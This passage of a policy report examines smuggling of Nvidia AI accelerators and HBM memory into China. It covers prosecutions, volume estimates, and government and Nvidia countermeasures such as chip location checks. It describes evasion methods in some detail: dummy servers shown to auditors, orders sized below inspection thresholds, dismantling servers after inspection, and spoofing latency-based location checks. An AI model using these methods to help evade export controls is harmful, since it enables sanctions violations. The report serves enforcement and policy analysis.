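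Bloomberg wrote in May 2026 that Chang had pleaded not guilty, but Constantin wrote in October that Chang had not appeared in court. Constantin's account is more likely to be right, because the U.S. Department of Justice called Chang a fugitive in March and a defendant normally has to appear before entering a plea.

Super Micro is not a defendant, as it pointed out on the day of the charges in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later said that the company had itself been deceived. In August an investigation led by its board found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the scheme, Gerut (2026) reported. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left. Liang had made a broader claim in May, saying that nobody at the company was involved except the people named in the indictment.

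### The Taiwanese indictment

On 24 August 2026, four days after Super Micro announced the result of that investigation, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a separate case, including two former Super Micro employees and a manager at Nvidia. The case concerns servers with the B300, a newer and more powerful accelerator than any named in the Super Micro charges.

Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the prosecutors' figures for 130 servers:

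| Route | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | Reached China |
| Directly to China | 16 | Reached China |
| Through Japan, then Hong Kong | 8 | Reached China |
| Not reported | 56 | Stopped; still in Taiwan |

So 74 servers got through. If each held eight accelerators, as servers of this type usually do, that would be 592 B300s. The group lost 43% of the servers it allegedly tried to export, a much larger share than Company-1 lost.

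Some of the defendants set up a company in Japan to handle the eight servers that went there. Japan is a close American ally with a large computer industry, so an order from a Japanese company might have attracted less attention than one from a new company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors also accuse some defendants of creating fake websites and falsifying information. A website costs little and can make a new company look like a business that needs AI servers, at least to someone who doesn't visit in person.

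It would be much less useful to someone who visited the company. According to the prosecutors' document, company staff must check a customer on site when it buys more than eight high-end servers. The Japanese shipment contained exactly eight. That could be a coincidence, but someone who knew the limit would have had an obvious reason to stay within it.

That can explain the 50 servers sent through Indonesia only if the buyers split them into at least seven orders. Otherwise, either staff visited the customer and were deceived, or somebody allowed the sale without a proper check. Prosecutors seem to suspect that somebody allowed it. They call the Nvidia manager, identified only by the family name Chang, the "key figure" responsible for authorising the release of the B300s. He is a different person from the Super Micro manager in the American case.

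The 16 servers sent directly to China are harder to understand. When goods go through a third country, the seller can normally list it on the paperwork as a permitted destination, but these servers didn't pass through one. The exporters must have described the goods falsely or found another way past Taiwanese controls. The public account doesn't explain how.

Prosecutors want the five-year maximum sentence for four of the nine, including the Nvidia manager, who they say showed a "clearly poor attitude" after the offence. Conspiracy to violate US export controls carries up to 20 years. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations quickly. Super Micro said the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its own cooperation with investigators. As of December 2026, no verdict appears to be public.

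### DeepSeek and the dismantled servers

Unlike the cases above, a better-known allegation about the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek has not led to criminal charges. In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell in China.

In that account, the buyers installed the servers in data centres in countries that were allowed to have them. Staff from the equipment suppliers inspected the installations and found what they expected. The buyers then took the servers apart and shipped the parts to China under false customs declarations.

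In the DeepSeek account, the real machines stay in place until the inspection is over, so an inspector can switch them on, test them and check every serial number without finding a problem. Only a later visit, or some way of tracking the chips, would reveal that they had left. In the Super Micro case, by contrast, the real machines had allegedly left before the inspection, and dummy servers had taken their place.

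Dismantling a server is also far easier than recovering components the way HBM smugglers try to. The accelerators usually sit on a baseboard that a technician can lift out whole, without melting any solder. They take up less space than complete servers, and customs officers may find them harder to identify.

Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and then taken apart. It called such smuggling "farfetched" but said it would follow up any tip it received. DeepSeek does not appear to have answered the allegation in public.

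There are reasons to take Nvidia's doubts seriously. Building a data centre is expensive, and each installation and removal involves technicians who could talk. DeepSeek could also have rented Blackwell chips abroad, which was generally legal at the time. But it may have preferred to use machines it controlled, or worried that the United States would restrict renting. A smuggler also might not need to build a data centre, because it could rent space in an existing one for a few months.

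The Super Micro charges, brought three months later, make the idea seem more plausible, because the defendants allegedly went as far as producing thousands of replicas and false data-centre leases to satisfy inspectors. But the charges do not mention DeepSeek, and they describe a different method. The DeepSeek account remains a press report that outsiders can't check, because it doesn't name a data centre, shipment or defendant.

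### When Chinese companies may use accelerators abroad

Chinese companies also use large numbers of accelerators in other countries without smuggling them. A company in Beijing can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on rented accelerators there and download the result. Bloomberg describes such rentals as generally allowed under US law.

The legal requirements depend on who buys the hardware, where it stays and, since November 2026, how much computing power the Chinese customer gets.

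| Arrangement | Licence needed under US rules? |
|---|---|
| A foreign data centre rents computing power to a Chinese company | Generally no until November 2026; now yes above a set amount |
| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys advanced accelerators | Yes, since November 2023 |
| A Thai or Malaysian company buys them for its own data centre | Generally no until November 2026; now usually yes |
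| That company sends them on to China | Yes, throughout the period of these cases |

EconoTimes notes an exception to the new requirement in the third row for buyers with headquarters in the United States.

The legal and illegal arrangements can look the same at first because in both, a little-known company in Southeast Asia suddenly orders hundreds of servers, and its real customer may be Chinese. A jump in Thailand's or Malaysia's imports is therefore weak evidence of smuggling on its own. A real computing rental business should have working servers, electricity bills and paying customers. Company-1 allegedly had false leases and a warehouse of replica servers instead.

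A data centre might run most of its servers for Chinese clients and send the rest to China, or rent its servers out for a year and export them when a newer model arrived. A buyer that answered honestly when ordering might still decide to resell later. The resale would need a licence, but the seller could not have discovered the plan at the time of the original sale.

Evidence occasionally comes from China. Bloomberg reports that the Chinese parent of another official Nvidia partner told the authorities in Beijing that it had bought Super Micro servers containing banned Nvidia chips. Buying such servers is not generally a crime in China, so a company there may have less reason to hide the purchase than its suppliers do.

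## How many accelerators were smuggled, and how good are the estimates?

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the most detailed published estimate, about 466,000 accelerators smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a range of 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. Nobody has counted the chips, so analysts start from the sellers, contracts and prosecutions they know about and guess how much smuggling they are missing. That guess affects the total more than anything else.

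### Counting the sellers

An older estimate, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 2024 alone. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number of chips smuggled into China that year at around 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Most of the estimate comes from multiplying the number of vendors selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each one sells.

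The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 such vendors in July 2024, and the two researchers found a similar number in their own search. Some vendors may have nothing to sell, and some of the biggest may not advertise, so the researchers used a range of 38 to 150 vendors. They assumed the average vendor sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

Their model repeatedly draws random values from these ranges, but using the midpoints gives a similar answer. Because the ranges are so wide, the calculation below uses each range's geometric mean as its midpoint (the square root of the product of its low and high values).

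- Vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75
- Chips per vendor: √(17 × 1,000) ≈ 130 a month, or 1,560 a year
- Total: 75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips a year

The full model also includes cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia that buy accelerators for their data centres and send some of them to China. Grunewald and Fist thought there was only about a one-in-five chance that smugglers were using both routes on a large scale in 2024. The total changes a great deal under other assumptions:

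| Assumption | Chips smuggled in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Midpoints, vendors only | 117,000 |
| Only the 25 vendors that the Wall Street Journal could verify | 39,000 |
| Each vendor sells 200 chips a year | 15,000 |
| Smugglers certainly used cloud companies too | 180,000 |

Sales per vendor are the weakest input. According to Grunewald and Fist, news reports suggest an average of about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of the range they used. They went higher because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, each involving at least as many chips as ten average vendors sell in a year. That is reasonable, but reporters are more likely to hear about big deals. Later allegations about bulk buyers in Southeast Asia, however, suggest that the model gave too little weight to the cloud companies.

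The researchers checked their result against 132 online listings. Among sellers who mentioned their stock, server listings averaged 1,200 accelerators and listings for individual cards averaged 400. Applying those averages to all 57 server listings and 75 card listings gives about 98,000 accelerators for sale. The researchers admit that this is a poor check, because some listings are probably fake and several brokers can advertise the same server.

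Estimates have also changed quickly. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would get only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand.

### Adding up sales contracts

In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors in three months. Its report, reposted as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, drew on sales contracts and interviews with people who knew about the deals.

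A contract is better evidence than an online listing, but it doesn't prove delivery. A server that passes through two dealers may also appear in two contracts. One seller accounted for almost $400 million of the total, so a mistake about that company could change the total substantially.

Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or roughly $42,000 each. At $60,000 each, it would be fewer than 17,000 chips. The higher count comes to 96,000 chips a year at that rate, about a third of the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. The two estimates are compatible because the Financial Times figure is a minimum for three months and makes no allowance for sales its reporters missed.

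### Working up from known cases

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as about two and a half.

The estimate combines two calculations. One uses the CNAS vendor method with updated inputs and gives about 700,000. The other starts from a list of alleged cases, discounts it for false claims and chips that never arrived, and divides the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light.

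The cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up almost 90% of that. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, for 111,000. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro hardware reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of both ranges lowers the total to about 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers it to 152,000. If a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, about 610,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, fairly close to the full model's estimate of 530,000.

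| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The 25% is little more than a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives the top of the range as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

The published estimates also share assumptions, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Half of Epoch AI's estimate uses the CNAS method, and a ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 216,000 chips for 2025 started from the CNAS figure. If vendors sell much less than CNAS assumed, all of these estimates are too high.

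### What the criminal cases add up to

Epoch AI's list includes press allegations, so the criminal cases alone total less. The table adds Greg Lui's case in California and the one in Taiwan, which both became public after Epoch AI's estimate. The value of Lui's servers is based on the average price in the Super Micro case. The middle column includes only hardware that prosecutors say reached China. For Super Micro, that is at least half, because prosecutors say in the indictment that most of the servers went there.

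| Case | Reached China, according to prosecutors | Most that could have |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 70,000 | 141,000 |
| Greg Lui | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| Singapore fraud case | None specified | 16,000 |
| Alan Hsu | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Taiwan, B300 servers | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Florida | 100 | 100 |
| **Total, in H100-equivalents** | **92,000** | **179,000** |

These totals are 14% and 27% of Epoch AI's central estimate. The real shares may be slightly lower because the two newer cases could include shipments from 2026.

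If the charges are true, the smaller total is a minimum, because any undiscovered shipments would add to it. Courts have confirmed a much lower minimum. Only Hsu's guilty plea gives a usable figure for how many accelerators arrived, and that figure is about 1,800, well under 1% of the estimate.

Cases that reach court are probably not typical either. Most involved an American seller, goods in the United States or an order big enough to attract an audit. A trader who buys 20 accelerators from a dealer in Malaysia and sends them to Shenzhen may avoid all three. Court cases also always underrepresent the most recent smuggling, because prosecutions take time. In the Super Micro case, charges came seven months after the BIS hold.

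If investigators mainly catch the largest schemes, they may have found a small share of the smugglers but a large share of the chips. Dividing by 25% would then overestimate the total. But a large scheme with convincing forged papers and no informant could be missing from every list, which would make the estimate too low.

### Customs gaps and missing servers

Researchers can use trade statistics to estimate smuggling without guessing how much of it is discovered. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would equal roughly 100,000 accelerators at about $31,000 each, the average in the Super Micro case.

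Smuggling could easily cause such a gap, because the Malaysian exporter has a reason to misdescribe the goods and the Chinese importer has much less reason to. But customs agencies often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's exports to China. Also, not every server contains restricted chips. Epoch AI says only that the data are consistent with smuggling.

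Searching for individual shipments finds far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so it would have missed shipments by smugglers careful enough not to name them.

Another approach is to compare what a company bought with what it has installed. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that an Nvidia audit in late 2025 found only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If all 50,000 missing chips were outside China, the result of the simplified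 calculation above would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000.

Grunewald, however, cites a newer allegation, reported in The Information, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Shipments arranged through one person's contacts would then equal about half of Epoch AI's total. The claim comes from two people who know her, and it is unclear how many of the chips were Megaspeed's.

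### Nvidia's view of the scale

For most of 2025, Nvidia insisted that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It also told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products was a "losing proposition" because Nvidia services and supports only authorised products.

A company training a large model needs thousands of accelerators to work together for weeks, so faults are expensive and the manufacturer's help is valuable. The lack of that help for smuggled accelerators probably makes some buyers prefer to rent abroad. But this doesn't show that few buy smuggled ones, and repair shops in Shenzhen were by then selling the support that Nvidia could not provide.

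Nvidia could no longer claim there was no evidence of smuggling after Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025. A year later, after a security firm reported finding 32 B300s in the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia argued instead that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

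Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further under oath in December 2026. *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that he admitted to House lawmakers that Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. Two days later he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

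Epoch AI's estimate may even be compatible with the description "a drop in the bucket", depending on what the smuggled chips are compared with. The 660,000 H100-equivalents are only about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Smuggling could therefore matter a great deal to Chinese AI companies even if it matters little to Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia could probably produce a better estimate than any outsider, because it has sales records and can ask its partners where the servers are. It does not appear to have published one. It has a commercial reason to play down smuggling, since tighter controls could reduce its sales. Grunewald and Fist were arguing for stronger enforcement, and a high estimate supports that argument.

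### Why nobody has an estimate for smuggled memory

No one appears to have published a comparable estimate for smuggled HBM. There are no known prosecutions whose quantities could be added up, and a decoy package would appear in customs records as an ordinary processor.

An analyst could estimate the amount of smuggled memory by taking the number of stacks Chinese companies used in accelerators and subtracting those they had stockpiled legally and those made in China. At present, the errors would be too large for the result to be useful. The estimate of Huawei's use over 2024 and 2025 alone varies by 3.3 million stacks, depending on how many packages failed. That range is more than twice the most stacks that Faraday's extra revenue could have bought.

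A useful estimate would need sales records from Samsung and SK hynix showing who bought loose stacks, and packaging houses' records showing which processors the stacks were attached to. Large memory orders for weak processors would then stand out. Analysts could also open a few dozen new Huawei accelerators and measure the share of memory that was Korean and made after December 2024. Multiplying that share by Huawei's production would give a rough figure for memory that arrived after the ban.

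## What did governments and companies do about these routes?

Governments and companies have done much more about smuggled accelerators than about smuggled memory. BIS has told sellers which customers to distrust, Taiwan has restricted sales to Huawei, and Nvidia has begun to check where some of its chips are. These measures do little about decoy packages, because the processor in a decoy is too weak to attract attention and the memory can't report its location.

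### BIS's warning signs for sellers

In May 2025 BIS published guidance on common ways of diverting AI chips and the red flags that should make a seller suspicious. The guidance added no new bans, but a seller who ignored a published red flag will struggle to convince a court that it suspected nothing.

The red flags match the cases prosecutors have brought. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists those in the complaint against the people behind ALX Solutions. ALX's customers had no apparent history of using such hardware, its papers named freight companies as the final recipients, and it took payments from companies that were not due to receive goods. ALX was founded 20 days after the licence requirement for the chips it exported, and it failed a BIS check in Singapore.

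The guidance also treats a data centre without enough power, cooling or space for its order as a warning sign. This is a sensible test for the third-country route, because a buyer who plans to send servers to China doesn't need a large data centre. But Company-1 allegedly got past a similar check with false leases. Two of the people accused of helping it worked for the seller, and warning signs don't help much when the employees who see them want the sale to go through.

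### Restrictions on Huawei and on Chinese subsidiaries

Since 15 June 2025, Taiwanese firms have needed a special permit to do business with Huawei or SMIC. TrendForce relayed a local report that Taiwanese technology companies reacted little to the change, with most saying they had already distanced themselves from Huawei or stopped supplying it. The requirement lets Taiwan act under its own law against direct sales to either company, but neither the TSMC case nor the Faraday allegation involved a direct sale.

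BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 concerned Chinese companies that buy accelerators through their own foreign subsidiaries. These purchases had required a licence since November 2023, but some sellers seem to have doubted this after May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips moved through this loophole in the following year (Tolomia, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, 2026). If that is right, the loophole may have mattered about as much as smuggling, which Epoch AI estimates at 466,000 accelerators over two years. But the Reuters figure comes from one unnamed person, and the chips may have stayed outside China.

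Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter. Both accounts could be true if the sales went through server makers or resellers that had not received such a letter.

BIS let data centres keep using the chips they already had. The guidance also did not cover front companies with no Chinese parent. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that there was another gap because foundries no longer had to check whether they were making advanced chips for Chinese shell companies. Warren and Moolenaar raised the same dispute over the January 2025 foundry rule with BIS.

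BIS can also restrict a buyer by name, but agencies may disagree about when to do it. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. He said that Commerce "has the pen", according to the Associated Press's *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

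### Checking where an accelerator is

A seller's checks mostly end when the goods arrive. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to cover what happens afterwards. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to help show whether someone had diverted the chip.

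The bill allows very different mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip itself. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that the department could choose inspections alone, and that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of surprise visits. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the Super Micro case supports the criticism, because the defendants allegedly had time to prepare dummies before the auditors came.

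A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, because no signal travels faster than light. Signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres and the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

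A slow network can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to copy the secret key that identifies the chip and place another device near the server to respond in the chip's place. The think tank CSET says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Bangkok from Shenzhen, though not to identify a building.

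The two main types of check would have worked very differently against the earlier schemes:

| Scheme | Periodic inspection | Signal from the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy servers in a warehouse (Super Micro case) | Allegedly defeated by the dummies | Would work if the buyer had to switch the servers on |
| Real servers removed after an inspection (DeepSeek allegation) | Would need another visit, preferably unannounced | Would work, because the chips would answer from China or fall silent |
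| Chips sold for use in the United States, then exported (Hsu) | Not required, because the bill covers chips sent abroad | Would work only if Nvidia built it into every chip and someone noticed the silence |

Chips in storage can't respond, so any system needs a deadline after which a missing response counts as a warning sign. Otherwise, a smuggler could claim that the servers were still in their boxes.

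In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of passing. It was not yet law in early December, and the final text could still differ from the committee's version.

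### Nvidia's own checks

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that buy accelerators and rent out their computing power. The software uses data from the servers and the delay in their replies to assess whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

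Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement, which applies only to neoclouds. It would not cover a front company posing as an ordinary business or an American customer.

Another reported change may be more useful against the Super Micro method. Nvidia now asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026). A buyer could otherwise use the delay as an excuse for keeping servers in boxes. Nvidia has not published these terms, and it may want the lists partly to decide who gets scarce chips.

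Nvidia was under heavy political pressure by then. Huang had stepped down on 12 November amid allegations of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) described him as newly reinstated by the end of the month. Bessent had publicly asked, "Did Nvidia know their client?" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China*).

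### Could location checks help with memory?

A memory stack has no network connection and does nothing until a processor uses it, so it can't respond to a message from a server in Singapore. Tracking the decoy processor would not help either, because nobody needs to switch it on before it reaches Shenzhen, and the workshop then throws it away.

The industry standard for HBM provides for a small register in each stack that holds the manufacturer, the production week and a serial number. If investigators could read that register in a new Huawei accelerator, Samsung or SK hynix could look up which customer had bought the stack. This would show where the memory left the legal market, but not where it went afterward. Tracing would also depend on the memory makers keeping good sales records and sharing them.

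Inspections could help if they began at the packaging house. An inspector could ask what a weak server processor was for, then visit a customer who was supposed to be using it. The Chip Security Act is about advanced AI chips, so it would probably not require these checks for a processor below the performance limits.

### Proposals for the decoy route

In February 2026, nine months before the new smuggling report, AI Frontiers published the most specific proposals for dealing with decoys. It called for BIS to send red-flag warnings to chipmakers, packaging houses and other vendors, telling them to watch for HBM packaged so that it is easy to remove.

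A warning like this would make it harder for a packaging house to claim ignorance. But it describes the loosely attached memory that SemiAnalysis suspected in 2025, and the smugglers in the November report may have used ordinary packages and accepted the damage. A better warning sign would be an order for expensive HBM for a processor too slow to need it. Samsung and SK hynix could check for this before they ship the memory, if the designer tells them the truth about the processor.

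AI Frontiers also called on BIS to investigate Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers. In the Faraday case, an investigation would be more useful than a general warning because BIS could ask for the customer's name and examine a package.

Its other suggestion was to pay whistleblowers. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would offer rewards funded by penalties and let people report violations anonymously. This suits the decoy route well because the paperwork may look normal, but packaging engineers, couriers, workshop staff and rival smugglers could all know about the smuggling. Insiders also helped investigators in the Gatekeeper case.

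A reward tied to a firm's own fine might be worth little, because a small private design firm in Asia may have few assets that the United States can seize. A common fund that also collected large penalties from other cases would be more attractive. The act was not one of the three bills cleared for the defence package in December, and it does not appear to have become law.

Officials may also be considering a duty on chip companies to prevent illegal exports, modelled on the rules that require banks to look out for illicit money. Bong Young-shik, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, gave this account in EconoTimes' *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap* (2026). He was discussing Nvidia, but a similar duty on memory makers would address the point where the decoy scheme begins.

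None of these proposals appears to have led to action against decoys by December 2026. The conditions BIS wrote into License Exception HBM and the foundry rule before the November report do not stop decoys. Since the report, neither BIS nor the South Korean government appears to have announced a measure aimed at the route. Samsung and SK hynix have said they comply with the rules but have announced no new checks on customers. The companies may have tightened their checks privately, and a month is a short time for a government to respond.

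### Do legal sales reduce smuggling?

US policy on direct sales changes what is worth smuggling. Chinese companies had no reason to smuggle Nvidia's H20 while Nvidia could sell it freely. The April 2025 restriction on H20 sales created an incentive to smuggle it, and the government's reversal that summer removed much of that incentive. The restriction also cut off a legal source of packaged memory, which would have made Huawei's accelerators, and the HBM inside them, more valuable.

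The strongest evidence that restrictions encourage smuggling is the Financial Times estimate that $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips were sold in the three months after the April change. But the Financial Times gave no figure for the previous three months, so the estimate doesn't show how much of that trade was new.

H200 licensing allowed legal sales on a much larger scale. Huamani and Rugaber reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) that by 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so if all the approved chips had been delivered, they would have exceeded the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved through 2025.

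The approved sales would also have brought at least 5.3 million stacks of HBM into China, since each H200 carries six stacks of HBM3E and AMD's chip carries eight. That is about 40% of the estimated stockpile from before the ban, and the memory is of a newer generation. AI Frontiers pointed out that H200s would let Chinese companies get better performance without importing HBM for their own chips.

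Most of the approved H200 sales probably never happened. Nvidia described its H200 shipments as "limited", and by November 2026 it had stopped them despite having approvals. HBM3E was reportedly selling for $4,000 a stack in Shenzhen early that month, so legal sales had not made memory smuggling unprofitable.

The H200 policy also left some buyers with reasons to smuggle. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an H200 made in Taiwan must first enter the United States, where a 25% tariff applies, to qualify for the easier review. On a chip costing about $23,000, the average for Hsu's accelerators, the tariff would be about $5,750. A smuggler who buys in Thailand avoids it. Legal buyers get Nvidia's support, which may well be worth the difference, but the policy doesn't help buyers who have no licence or want a newer chip. The Taiwanese charges, for example, concern B300s, which are too powerful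 for the easier review.

Recent changes could test the argument. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with a total of more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. One of the other bills attached to the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The third, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those made by the Dutch company ASML, which CXMT relies on. All three measures could make foreign memory more valuable in China. That is not necessarily a reason to reject them, since smugglers may replace only a small part of what legal trade would have supplied.

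### Do legal sales weaken enforcement?

Legal sales can make smuggling harder to prove. Before 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence that someone had broken US rules. Once some H200s are legal, an investigator has to trace the individual chip. The policy change also complicated the Gatekeeper case, in which the defence asked for White House records about the change.

Morrison Foerster nevertheless expected enforcement to continue, and it has. Prosecutors brought the Super Micro case and charged Greg Lui after the H200 rule took effect. The firm's more practical concern was that licensed trade needs extra staff to check that buyers keep to the conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the January 2026 rule to bring about 100 more licence applications a year. Each application involves supply figures, laboratory tests and a list of certain remote users,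 and BIS promised to routinely confirm the relevant details.

BIS has a small budget for this work. AI Frontiers wrote that the president had requested $303 million for the agency, 60% more than its budget at the time, which implies a budget of about $189 million. Congress approved a 23% increase for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, including several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster. On the same base, the increase would bring the budget to about $233 million, roughly $70 million less than the request.

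Neither source gives the number of enforcement staff, and BIS's $233 million annual budget also has to pay for writing rules and reviewing licences. Company-1 allegedly sent $510 million of servers to China within a few weeks, more than twice that budget.
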